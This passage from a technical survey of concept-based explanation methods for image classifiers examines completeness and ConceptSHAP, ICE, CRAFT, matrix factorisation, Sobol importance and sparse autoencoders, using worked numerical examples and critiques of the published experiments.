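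*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves that, for a single yes-or-no concept and two classes, the main term of completeness reduces to how well the concept predicts the network's output. Suppose half of the images contain wheels, and the network predicts "vehicle" for 90% of those and 30% of the rest. Guessing "vehicle" matches the network's output for 90% of the images with wheels, and guessing "not a vehicle" matches it for 70% of the others, so the recovered accuracy is 80%. This accuracy is the same whether the network uses wheels or something that usually appears with them, so completeness shares TCAV's weakness with correlated concepts.

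### Why concepts need judging as a set

Yeh and colleagues use the exclusive-or function, XOR, to show why whole sets of concepts need a score. Suppose three concepts are each present in an image with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and a network outputs 1 if an odd number of them are present and 0 otherwise. Knowing whether each of the first two is present doesn't help predict the output. If both are present, for example, the output is 1 if the third is present and 0 if it is absent. Two concepts therefore give an accuracy of 0.5, the same as guessing, and a completeness of (0.5 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0. All three give a completeness of 1.

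A score for single concepts misses this. One smooth function that agrees with the three-way XOR is

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 - (1 - 2x_1)(1 - 2x_2)(1 - 2x_3)\big],$$

and its derivative along the first concept is $(1 - 2x_2)(1 - 2x_3)$. Four combinations give an output of 1. The derivative is +1 for (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and −1 for (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The TCAV score is 2/4 = 0.5, which is the value that TCAV's significance test treats as meaningless. By symmetry the other two concepts also score 0.5, so TCAV would reject all three concepts that determine the output.

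In the reviews NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper, one reviewer called the example pathological, because a subset of concepts usually carries some information. The reviewer also saw a practical problem, which is that if having only two of the three concepts provides no benefit, gradient descent gets no signal that it is on the right track until it has nearly found the third.

### What the training changes and what it leaves alone

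Accuracy moves in jumps, so gradient descent cannot maximise it directly. Yeh and colleagues instead maximise the logarithm of the probability that the recovered prediction gives to the correct class, and add a regulariser $R$ meant to keep the concepts readable:

$$\max_{v_1, \dots, v_m,\, \psi} \; \sum_{x} \log h_y(\psi(s(x))) + R(v_1, \dots, v_m).$$

Training updates the concept vectors and $\psi$ but keeps the encoder $g$ and the head $h$ frozen, so the network under study does not change. The best $\psi$ depends on the concept vectors, and a second NeurIPS reviewer asked whether $\psi$ would have to be re-optimised after every change to them. Yeh and colleagues instead update both together, which takes less computation.

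The regulariser has two terms. If $N_k$ is the set of the $K$ training patches most similar to concept $k$, then

$$R = \lambda_1 \frac{1}{mK} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \sum_{a \in N_k} a \cdot v_k \; - \; \lambda_2 \frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{j \neq k} v_j \cdot v_k.$$

The first term is the average similarity between each concept vector and its $K$ nearest patches, where Yeh and colleagues set $K$ to half the average number of images in a class. Raising this term moves each vector towards a region where patches lie close together, so the examples shown to a reader resemble one another. The second term subtracts the average similarity between different concept vectors, which pushes them apart.

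The second term rewards opposite vectors more than perpendicular ones, because their dot product is −1 rather than 0. The first term limits this in layers that set negative sums to zero. Activations there contain no negative numbers, so a vector and its opposite cannot both have patches close to them.

The user has to choose $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$, $\beta$, the number of concepts, the layer and the form of $\psi$. Yeh and colleagues advise starting near the output and moving back until reaching a layer the user is "happy with", a criterion the second reviewer found too subjective. They suggest using the largest $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ that still leave completeness high, usually above 0.95. They set both weights to 0.1 for a set of synthetic images and to 10 for animal photographs, where a deeper network made the optimisation harder. Within each dataset, the results were fairly stable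 as the weights changed. On the synthetic images, completeness stayed above 0.93 for weights between 0.05 and 0.3.

### ConceptSHAP: dividing the credit

Completeness belongs to a whole set, so it does not say which concepts matter most. To divide it up, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. They call the result ConceptSHAP. Imagine adding the concepts one at a time in every possible order, and recording how much completeness rises when concept $i$ arrives. The average rise is its importance:

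$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{i\}} \frac{(m - |S| - 1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{i\}) - \eta(S)\big],$$

where $C$ is the full set of $m$ concepts and $S$ runs over the subsets that leave out $i$.

Two concepts can be added in only two orders. Suppose concept A alone has a completeness of 0.5, concept B alone 0.3, and both together 0.9.

| Order | Rise from A | Rise from B |
|---|---|---|
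| A, then B | 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The two values add up to 0.9, the completeness of the pair. Shapley values always sum to the completeness of the full set of concepts. They also give equal credit to interchangeable concepts and none to a concept that never changes completeness. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies these properties together with an additivity condition. In the XOR example, completeness rises from 0 to 1 when the last of the three concepts is added, whichever it is, so each gets 1/3.

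Equal credit makes a concept look half as important if the method finds it twice. If A and B were copies of each other, with a completeness of 0.9 whether used alone or together, each would get 0.45 instead of 0.9.

The number of subsets doubles with every added concept, and 53 concepts have about nine quadrillion subsets, so Yeh and colleagues estimate the values by regression. They also define a version for a single class, which measures completeness only on that class's images.

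ConceptSHAP can rank concepts differently than their direct effects on the output do. Yeh and colleagues ran their method on a convolutional network that labels film reviews as positive or negative, using runs of ten words as patches. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. The first contained blunt criticism, such as "awful" and "waste", and the second milder negative phrasing. Appending five examples of a concept to every test review lowered the average score from 0.516 to 0.103 for the blunt concept and to 0.364 for the milder one. Yet the milder concept had the higher ConceptSHAP value, 0.306 against 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it helps explain weakly negative reviews, which the blunt concept cannot. A concept with a strong effect on the network may add little completeness if other concepts already account for the predictions where it appears.

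The four published values add up to 0.901, although they should add up to 0.97. The regression estimate may account for the difference.

### Five shapes out of fifteen

To test the method against a known answer, Yeh and colleagues generated images containing up to 15 kinds of shape, such as a cross, each present with probability 0.5. Colours and positions were random. Every image had 15 yes-or-no labels that depended only on the first five shapes. For example, one label was true if shape 2 or shape 5 was present, and another was the XOR of shapes 2 and 3. The other ten shapes were distractions, so a good method should return the first five.

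Each method produced five concepts. Twenty graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning looked at the ten patches nearest to each concept vector and picked the shape the patches had in common. Every student saw the results of two methods, so eight students judged each method. Yeh and colleagues also computed an alignment score automatically. It measures how accurately the best-matching concept predicts whether a shape is in the image, averaged over the five relevant shapes. Guessing would give 0.5.

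| Method | Correct shapes (of 5) | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 0.876 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 0.864 |
| ACE with grid patches | 3.0 | 0.741 |
| ACE with segments | 2.75 | not reported |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. According to Yeh and colleagues, the other methods failed by finding the same shape twice, mixing two shapes in one concept, or returning a distraction.

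The ACE results are the least informative, because Yeh and colleagues built both versions themselves. They sorted the pieces into 15 clusters and kept the five with the best TCAV scores, and in one version they replaced ACE's segments with grid patches. The k-means comparison is more informative about the value of optimisation. K-means used the same patch activations as the optimised method and returned the same number of vectors, so the main difference was the fitting criterion. Replacing the clustering criterion with completeness and the regulariser raised the average from 3.75 correct shapes to 5.

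The study was still an easy case for the new criterion, because the labels came from exactly five concepts and the method had to return five. The study also does little to answer the reviewer's worry about XOR. Several labels involved XOR, but every relevant shape also affected labels that didn't involve XOR, so gradient descent could find each shape without first finding the others.

A later experiment on the same kind of images suggests that fitting concepts to a prediction task can make them less likely to each represent a single thing. Wang, Li and colleagues regenerated the dataset in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) to test BotCL, a network that learns its concepts and its classifier together. With 15 concepts, BotCL reached an accuracy of 0.998, compared with 0.747 for a classifier built on k-means concepts. But on a measure of whether each concept covers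 a single shape, BotCL scored 0.744 and k-means 0.978. BotCL is not a method for explaining an existing network, and Wang and colleagues did not test the vectors of Yeh and colleagues. Still, the result shows that a set of concepts can support very accurate classification even when several of them each represent more than one thing.

### Fifty kinds of animal

Yeh and colleagues next applied the method to Animals with Attributes, a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The network was an Inception-V3 with a test accuracy of 90%. They used 26,905 images for training and 2,965 for evaluation. They fitted 70 concept vectors, then removed one of any pair with a dot product above 0.95, which left 53.

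Seventeen of the 70 vectors were near-copies of others, even though the regulariser has a term designed to push vectors apart. The relative sizes of its two terms help to explain this. Both have a weight of 10, but the second term averages over 70 × 69 = 4,830 ordered pairs, while the first averages over only 70 concepts. Turning one perpendicular pair into exact copies therefore worsens the regulariser by 10 × 2/4,830, or about 0.004, while moving one vector closer to its nearest patches by 0.05 improves it by 10 × 0.05/70, or about 0.007. Moving a vector into a dense group of patches that another vector already occupies can therefore improve the regulariser overall.

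Many of the concepts were important for several classes. Patches of grass mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. A concept with an oval head and large round black eyes was important for rabbits, squirrels and weasels, and one with a more rectangular head was important for lions, tigers and gorillas, among others. The method can find background correlations, such as grass, because it optimises for whatever helps recover the prediction.

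The method reached a higher completeness than ACE, k-means and PCA across different numbers of concepts, both here and on the synthetic shapes. By itself this shows mainly that the optimisation worked, because only this method optimised its vectors for completeness. A more useful comparison was with a version that kept the regulariser but dropped the completeness term, which had much lower completeness on both datasets. Vectors can therefore lie among similar patches and differ from one another without recovering the prediction, which is direct evidence for the main objection to clustering.

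There is less evidence that people understand the animal concepts. Yeh and colleagues displayed the most important concepts for each class, but only those with an average similarity above 0.8 to their nearest patches in the class. A NeurIPS reviewer wrote that they would not have expected the method to produce concepts people could understand from its description alone, and asked for a human study on these photographs or on ImageNet. The paper's human study covers only the synthetic shapes.

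### Remixed vectors are just as complete

The reviewer's doubt has a mathematical basis. Leave out the threshold and the scaling, as Yeh and colleagues do when they restate the score in their 2022 review, so that the scores of a patch are plain dot products. Put the concept vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$, and the scores of a patch with activation $a$ are $s = V^\top a$. Now replace the concepts with mixtures of themselves, $W = VM$, where $M$ is any invertible $m \times m$ matrix. The new scores are

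$$s' = W^\top a = M^\top V^\top a = M^\top s.$$

No information has disappeared, because multiplying $s'$ by the inverse of $M^\top$ gives back $s$. A new map $\psi'$ can do this first and then apply the old one to every patch:

$$\psi'(s') = \psi\big((M^\top)^{-1} s'\big) = \psi(s).$$

The rebuilt activations are identical, so the head makes the same predictions and the two sets of concepts have the same completeness. A two-layer network needs no extra capacity for this, because its first layer's weights can include the multiplication.

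For example, let "wheel" be the direction (1, 0) and "grass" the direction (0, 1) in a two-dimensional space. A patch with activation (3, 1) has a wheel score of 3 and a grass score of 1. If we replace the concepts with $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the scores become $4/\sqrt{2}$ and $2/\sqrt{2}$. Dividing their sum and difference by $\sqrt{2}$ recovers the original scores, 3 and 1. The new scores therefore keep all the information, but the reader now has to interpret "wheel plus grass" and "wheel minus grass".

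The completeness objective alone therefore determines at most a subspace, the set of all weighted combinations of the concept vectors. It does not determine which directions within that subspace serve as the concepts. That choice still affects the importance scores, because ConceptSHAP would divide the same total differently for two pairs of concepts that span the same subspace.

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, studied when the directions can be determined uniquely. They assumed that a known number of real factors generated the images and that the encoder stores a linear mixture of them. A method identifies the factors if it is guaranteed to recover each one separately, though possibly in a different order and at a different scale. PCA identifies them only if they are uncorrelated, vary by different amounts and lie at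 right angles in activation space. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, does not require right angles, but the factors must be independent and at most one can follow a normal distribution.

Real concepts often break these conditions. Leemann and colleagues describe a network that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, because most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds. An explanation that mixed darkness with the lantern's shape would hide that mistake. They prove that the directions of correlated factors can still be recovered if each factor changes different pixels, but this is a further assumption about the images, and recovering the prediction guarantees neither this nor the earlier conditions.

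The method of Yeh and colleagues relies on the threshold and the regulariser to distinguish a set of vectors from mixtures of them. The threshold breaks the exact equivalence, because mixing the vectors changes which products fall below $\beta$. On the animal photographs, however, $\beta$ was 0, so the threshold removed only negative products.

The first term of the regulariser probably matters more. If some patches show only wheels and others only grass, the "wheel" and "grass" vectors have a similarity of 1 with their nearest patches, while either mixture of the two reaches only 0.71, so the regulariser favours the readable pair. But if wheels and grass always appear together, in patches that cover half of the picture, a vector halfway between them has a similarity of 1 and the separate concepts reach only 0.71. The term favours directions where many patches lie, much as k-means does. ACE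 keeps the segments nearest each cluster centre, which has a similar effect. Yeh and colleagues thus stopped using clustering to choose concepts but kept something like it to make them readable.

PCA also shows that completeness and readability are separate. Yeh and colleagues prove that PCA maximises a squared-error version of completeness if the head preserves all distances between activations, the network makes perfect predictions, there is one patch per image, and both the concept scores and the map from scores back to activations are linear. They call these conditions extremely stringent. A real head can respond strongly to a small difference in activation, so the directions that best reconstruct the activations may not be the ones that best recover the prediction. Even when PCA maximises completeness, its directions need not be meaningful to people.

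### What the learned map contributes

Completeness counts everything that $\psi$ can extract from the concept scores, including information that a reader would not associate with the concepts. Suppose that a method finds only two concepts, "grass" and "sky", in photographs of horses and cows. Both are absent wherever the animal stands, so the 49 pairs of scores trace a rough outline of its body. A flexible $\psi$ could learn to recognise the outline and produce activations typical of a horse, which the frozen head would then classify as "horse". The two concepts would have high completeness, but a reader would conclude that the network recognises horses by grass and sky, even though $\psi$ had used the animal's outline.

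Even with the head frozen, $\psi$ can compute the class itself and then output any activation that the head assigns to that class. This weakens the first reason Yeh and colleagues gave for recovering the prediction through activation space.

The map is large enough to make such shortcuts plausible. For VGG-16 with five concepts, the concept vectors contain 5 × 512 = 2,560 parameters. A map from 245 scores through 500 hidden units to 25,088 activations has about 12.7 million, roughly 5,000 times as many. This is far from the simple surrogate that Kumar and Ahuja ask for. They count a million trained parameters even in a smaller version of the map, which works on one averaged vector per image.

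Yeh and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 review that even a random direction in activation space gives scores that contain predictive information. In the extreme case, without the threshold and the scaling, any 512 vectors that span a 512-dimensional space have a completeness of 1, whatever they depict. A completeness of 0.9 therefore means little without knowing what the same number of random vectors would score. When Kumar and Ahuja later made such a comparison, random concepts scored higher than perfect ones.

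Researchers found a similar problem in concept bottleneck models, which first predict labelled concepts and then classify from those predictions alone. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes how extra information about the data leaks when the concept predictions are graded instead of yes-or-no. The scores of Yeh and colleagues are also graded, and they come from 49 positions.

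This objection applies less to the comparisons between methods than to the scores themselves. If the map $\psi$ could recover the prediction from any set of vectors, k-means and PCA would have reached the same completeness as the optimised vectors, and they did not. The objection applies even less to the human study, because the students saw only patches and never used $\psi$.

### A sufficient set can leave concepts out

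In *ECLAD* (2022), Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe compared ACE and Yeh and colleagues' method with their own, also called ECLAD, which clusters activations pixel by pixel. They created six synthetic datasets with known contents and trained five kinds of convolutional network on them, repeating the runs with 20 random seeds. Yeh and colleagues' optimised concepts matched the location of the relevant features less well than ACE's did. Part of the reason may be that the activation grid is coarse and they had to enlarge it to the size of the image, while ACE's segments follow the edges of simple shapes closely. A later paper from the same line of work, *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (2025), found that Yeh and colleagues' method gave inconsistent results from one network to another on time-series data.

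The simplest of these datasets has one class of images containing the letter A and another containing the letter B, with a plus sign in every image as a distraction. For one ResNet-34, the optimised set included two concepts related to B and none related to A. Posada-Moreno and colleagues point out that B is enough, because an image without a B must contain an A. Their own method found separate concepts for both letters in the same network, so the activations did distinguish A. (ACE missed the A as well, although it has no objective that would make the letter redundant.)

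A second letter does not help recover the prediction, so finding it does not improve completeness. But someone who wants to know whether the network would recognise an A independently of the other letter, for example in an image with both letters or neither, needs the concept that the method left out.

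## Fitting vectors to reconstruct activations: ICE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders

A method needs a vector for the A to reconstruct the activations of images that show an A, even if knowing whether a B is present is enough to recover the prediction. This is the main attraction of reconstruction error as an explanation objective. Reconstruction uses only the encoder $g$, so it covers whatever produces strong activations, including things that the head $h$ ignores.

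Let the matrix $A$ hold one activation vector per row, for $n$ pieces of image and $d$ filters. A reconstruction method looks for $m$ concept vectors, which form the columns of a matrix $V$, and for a matrix of coefficients $U$ such that

$$A \approx UV^\top.$$

Row $i$ of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in piece $i$. The squared reconstruction error, summed over all pieces, is $\lVert A - UV^\top \rVert_F^2$. The methods differ mainly in how they restrict $U$ and $V$.

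### Concepts that can only add up

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every number in $U$ and $V$ to be zero or positive, so one concept can never cancel part of another. It suits layers whose activations are never negative.

Suppose a layer has three filters, and three patches show a wheel, some grass, and a wheel on grass. NMF might factorise their activations as

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

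The wheel vector is (2, 1, 0) and the grass vector is (0, 1, 3). The mixed patch contains one of each. K-means with two clusters would group the mixed patch with the grass, because that grouping has the smallest total squared distance to the cluster centres (2.5), and the description of the mixed patch would then omit the wheel.

The restriction also limits the remixing that leaves completeness unchanged. "Wheel minus grass" would be (2, 0, −3), which is not allowed in NMF because it has a negative entry. In this example, no other pair of non-negative vectors rebuilds all three patches exactly, apart from changes of scale and order. But this uniqueness depends on having one patch with only a wheel and one with only grass. If the only patches were (4, 3, 3) and (2, 3, 6), which mix wheel and grass in proportions of 2:1 and 1:2, NMF could use the two patches themselves as concept vectors with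 no error.

Finding the best $U$ and $V$ together is computationally hard. Finding one is easy when the other is fixed, so the usual algorithm alternates between the two until the error stops falling. It ends at a local minimum, so different starting points can lead to different concepts.

### ICE: one coefficient per concept and position

In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2021) replaced ACE's segments with feature maps. Their method, ICE, passes whole images through the encoder and applies non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to the activation vectors at all grid positions. With a 7 × 7 grid, 50 images give 2,450 vectors. NMF assigns each position one coefficient per concept, and a concept's 49 coefficients for an image form a coarse map of where the concept appears.

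"Invertible" refers to the way back. Multiplying the coefficients by the concept vectors gives an approximate grid of activations, which the head can process. Many networks, including ResNet50, average the last grid over its positions and then apply one linear layer. If the layer has weights $w$ and bias $b$ for a class, the class score of the rebuilt grid is

$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \bar{u}_j \,(w \cdot v_j),$$

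where $\bar{u}_j$ is the average coefficient of concept $j$ over the grid. Each concept therefore contributes $\bar{u}_j (w \cdot v_j)$, and the contributions and the bias add up exactly to the reconstructed score.

If the three patches above make up one image, the average coefficients are 1 for the wheel and 2/3 for the grass. With $w = (1, 0, -0.5)$ and $b = 0.5$, the wheel contributes 1 × 2 = 2 and the grass contributes 2/3 × (−1.5) = −1, so the score is 0.5 + 2 − 1 = 1.5. A reader can do this arithmetic by hand, whereas the map that Yeh and colleagues train has millions of parameters.

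The concepts' contributions sum to the network's score only if the reconstruction is perfect and the head is linear. A small reconstruction error does not guarantee a small error in the score. If several non-linear layers follow the cut, the effect of one concept depends on which others are present, so the contributions no longer sum to the score.

Zhang and colleagues compared several kinds of matrix factorisation on how closely the explanation approximates the network and how meaningful the concepts are to people. They report that NMF performed best, based on computational tests and experiments with human participants.

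According to *CRAFT*, ICE finds localised concepts, treating grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different things. This is hard to reconcile with ICE's factorisation, which fits the same vectors to every position. ICE would separate the two patches of grass only if the encoder gave them different activations, perhaps because of what surrounds them.

### CRAFT: crops and sub-concepts

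Fel, Picard and colleagues apply NMF to random square crops in *CRAFT*. They enlarge each crop to the network's input size and average its activations over the grid, which gives one vector per crop. Crops need no grey filling, and many networks train on cropped images, so crops should resemble a network's training images more than ACE's stretched segments do. For the class "chain saw", the method found concepts that seem to show the engine, the blade, a person's head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

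CRAFT uses images that the network assigns to the class, correctly or not. Fel, Picard and colleagues reason that using only correctly classified images could hide biases and failures. To describe a new image, CRAFT keeps $V$ fixed and finds the non-negative coefficients that best reconstruct the image's activation.

ACE and ICE both require the user to choose a layer. *CRAFT* argues that no single layer suits every concept, because the last layers of a classifier give all images of a class similar activations, and different concepts can merge in the process. When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it, computes their activations at an earlier layer and factorises these. This splits the concept into sub-concepts, and the user can repeat the step at a still earlier layer.

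To test the sub-concepts, Fel, Picard and colleagues recruited 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people. For each question, participants saw five crops from one class and had to pick the one that belonged to a different concept, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Experts were right 70.19% of the time for concepts and 74.81% for sub-concepts, a difference that was not statistically significant ($p = 0.18$). The other participants were right 61.08% of the time for concepts and 67.03% for sub-concepts ($p = 0.043$).

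In a second task, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which group it fit better. They chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a crop usually resembles the images in a narrower group more closely than those in a broader one, even if the split doesn't reflect a distinction the network makes.

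### Importance from random changes

CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score, because the derivatives behind it are noisy, especially at layers far from the output. It multiplies each concept's coefficient by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation, and records the class score $Y$ that the head computes from it. Repeating this many times shows how much of the variation in $Y$ comes from each concept. The measure is the total Sobol index, which comes from sensitivity analysis:

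$$T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

Here $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the random numbers of all concepts except $i$. The numerator is the average variance that remains when only concept $i$ can change.

In the wheel and grass example, the score becomes $0.5 + 2M_1 - M_2$. The variance of a uniform random number between 0 and 1 is 1/12, so the wheel contributes 4/12 to the score's variance and the grass contributes 1/12. Their indices are therefore 0.8 and 0.2. The indices don't show that the grass lowers the score, because squaring the coefficients removes their signs.

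The index also includes interactions. If the score were $M_1 M_2$, each concept would matter only in the presence of the other, and both indices would be 4/7. They add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction. Unlike ConceptSHAP, Sobol indices therefore do not divide a fixed total among the concepts.

Fel, Picard and colleagues compared the two rankings in deletion and insertion tests on more than 100,000 images, editing the coefficients instead of the pixels. The class score fell and recovered faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking. The advantage also appeared when they replaced NMF with other factorisations, so it seems to come from the importance measure rather than the concepts.

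### From a concept back to the pixels

CRAFT averages over the grid, so its coefficients do not show where a concept is in the image. A heatmap method can locate the concept if it can compute how each pixel affects the coefficient. This is difficult because the coefficients come from an optimisation, which gives no simple formula to differentiate.

CRAFT uses implicit differentiation to calculate how the coefficients change with the activation. The best coefficients satisfy certain equations, which must still hold after a small change in the activation. Differentiating these equations gives the rates of change without differentiating through every step of the solver. Roughly, positive coefficients respond as they would in ordinary least squares, and coefficients held at zero stay there. Applying the chain rule through the encoder then gives the coefficients' rates of change with respect to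 the pixels.

In one example, a ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. CRAFT's heatmaps located two concepts, dirt and ski pants, both common in training pictures of people shovelling snow or soil. This suggests that the network mistook the astronaut's trousers for ski pants.

To measure whether such explanations help, *CRAFT* used a benchmark in which people study a network's predictions with explanations, then predict its output on new images. The utility score is their accuracy divided by that of people who studied the predictions without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

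| Images | Best heatmap method | ACE | CRAFT, concepts only | CRAFT with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 1.34 | 1.15 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| Leaves | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Red foxes and kit foxes | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The husky and wolf task tested whether people could spot a bias in the network. Accuracy averaged about 62% without explanations and 94% with CRAFT. For the leaves, which untrained people find hard to classify, CRAFT barely beat the best heatmap. For the foxes, chosen to represent complicated failures, no method beat the baseline, and accuracy was about 52% with CRAFT, compared with 60% without explanations.

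CRAFT beat ACE in all three cases, even without its heatmaps. The two methods cut images, find vectors and rank them differently, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of replacing k-means with NMF.

### One problem under four constraints

Fel, Boutin and colleagues show in their 2023 framework that these methods all solve the same problem, which is a form of dictionary learning. In their account, Fel and colleagues minimise the reconstruction error each time and change only the constraint:

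$$\min_{U,V} \lVert A - UV^\top \rVert_F^2 \;\text{ subject to }\; \begin{cases} \text{one 1 and otherwise zeros in each row of } U & \text{(k-means)} \\ V^\top V = I & \text{(PCA)} \\ U \ge 0,\; V \ge 0 & \text{(NMF)} \\ U = q(A),\; \text{at most } L \text{ non-zeros per row} & \text{(sparse autoencoder)} \end{cases}$$

In the last line, $q$ is a neural network that computes the coefficients. The k-means constraint allows each item only one concept, with a coefficient of 1, so k-means reconstructs every activation as the nearest cluster centre. The reconstruction always looks like a typical activation, but it cannot combine several concepts.

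The unification covers only the clustering step of ACE, because the vectors that ACE finally scores come from TCAV's classifiers. It does not cover the method of Yeh and colleagues, whose objective depends on the head.

PCA's coefficients can take any value, which gives it the lowest possible reconstruction error for a given number of vectors. But when PCA is used to explain a single class, it may miss a feature that every image contains, such as a dog's head, because it captures variation. It can also reconstruct activations with negative values, which the layer could never produce.

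*Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues, 2023) introduces CDISCO, which uses the closely related singular value decomposition. CDISCO averages each image's activations over the grid, finds perpendicular directions of high variance, and ranks them by the product of activation and gradient. One direction for "police van" responded to both vehicle parts and dog paws. To separate such mixtures, CDISCO clusters the images that respond most to a direction and points a new vector at the centre of each cluster. For "police van", this separated the police logo from the dog fur. The final vectors need not be perpendicular, and clustering again makes them readable.

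Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) described an earlier version, without the clustering, in *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition*. They asked 30 people to find the odd one out among five highlighted images, and the participants were right 88% of the time. Hiding the pixels of the top concept reduced performance on about 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and hiding those of the top five concepts affected 962.

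### NMF as a compromise

Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared PCA, k-means and NMF on the last layer before the class scores, using ten ImageNet classes and three convolutional networks. The table gives the results for ResNet50. Lower is better for every measure except the share of zero coefficients, where higher is better.

| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
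| Share of zero coefficients | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Change in vectors between subsets of the data | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Difference between original and rebuilt distributions | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance of rebuilt activations from real ones | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

They favoured NMF because it does reasonably well on all five measures. Its error is close to PCA's, and its vectors are much more stable. NMF is not the sole winner on any measure for this network, though, so the measures alone do not settle the choice. Someone who cared most about stability would choose k-means. None of the measures involves the head or human judgement, so the argument that NMF is readable depends on the user studies of ICE and CRAFT.

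Their result about importance scores is more definite, but it applies only to the layer before the class scores. At that layer, the class score is a linear function of the activation, so each concept makes a fixed contribution $c_j = u_j (w \cdot v_j)$, as in ICE. Removing a concept lowers the score by exactly $c_j$, regardless of which other concepts have been removed. Removing the concepts with the largest contributions first therefore lowers the score as much as possible at every step.

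Fel, Boutin and colleagues prove that, for a linear score, four existing methods rank concepts by their contributions and so produce this optimal order. Gradient-times-input multiplies each coefficient by its derivative, and integrated gradients averages derivatives along a path from a baseline. Occlusion removes one concept at a time, and RISE removes random sets of them. All four methods are also optimal on a third test, which correlates the importance of randomly removed concepts with the change in the output.

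The theorem does not cover TCAV or Sobol indices, and the linear case shows why. TCAV's derivative, $w \cdot v_j$, leaves out how much of the concept the image contains. The Sobol index is proportional to the squared contribution, $c_j^2$, so it loses the sign. With contributions of 2 and −3, the indices are 0.31 and 0.69, so a deletion test that followed them would remove the negative contribution first and raise the class score. If all contributions are positive, the Sobol order is optimal too.

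The proof takes the concept vectors as given, so a ranking can be optimal even if the vectors are poor. The proof also does not extend to the earlier layers that CRAFT's recursion uses. In tests on ResNet50, importance scores were less faithful in layers further from the output.

Scores for single images can reveal more than a ranking for the whole class. In the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept for 90% of the images. For the images where a pile of round yellow objects was most important, the network was right only 40% of the time. The scores also suggested that the network had classified an orange as a lemon because both have the same kind of peel.

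### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rebuilds activations from a few concepts at a time. In its usual form, it computes the coefficients of an activation $a$ in one step and then adds up the concept vectors:

$$u = \sigma(Wa + b), \qquad \hat{a} = Vu,$$

where $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $V$ by gradient descent, while the network under study stays fixed. It minimises the squared distance between $a$ and $\hat{a}$, usually together with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. Another version, TopK, keeps only the largest coefficients. With a limit of two, it would turn (3, 0.5, 2, 0.1) into (3, 0, 2, 0).

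A sparse autoencoder's coefficients are non-negative, as in NMF, but its concept vectors can contain negative numbers. There are typically more vectors than filters, which allows for superposition. Without a limit on the coefficients, this many vectors could reconstruct any activation perfectly without representing anything recognisable. Training therefore keeps the coefficients sparse, which serves the same purpose as using a small number of concepts in ICE and CRAFT.

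Sparse autoencoders also scale well, since they process the data in small batches. Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained them on all 1.28 million ImageNet training images, from which ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, produces over 60 million vectors. At the same sparsity, their autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately than two variants of NMF.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to five early layers of InceptionV1, an older convolutional network that researchers had already examined neuron by neuron. One family of its neurons detects curves, with each neuron responding to a particular orientation, but some orientations had no neuron. Gorton tested the features the autoencoders learned on artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some features matched the known neurons, and others responded to the missing orientations.

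Other features separated the meanings of polysemantic neurons. One neuron responded to boundaries with fur on one side, and the autoencoder split it into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one. Another neuron, which responded to curves in two very different orientations, split mainly into two features that each responded to one curve and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton trained new autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty, the double feature became weaker and the single ones stronger. This supports the idea that the double feature was a failure of the autoencoder, but also shows that the features depend on a setting the user chooses.

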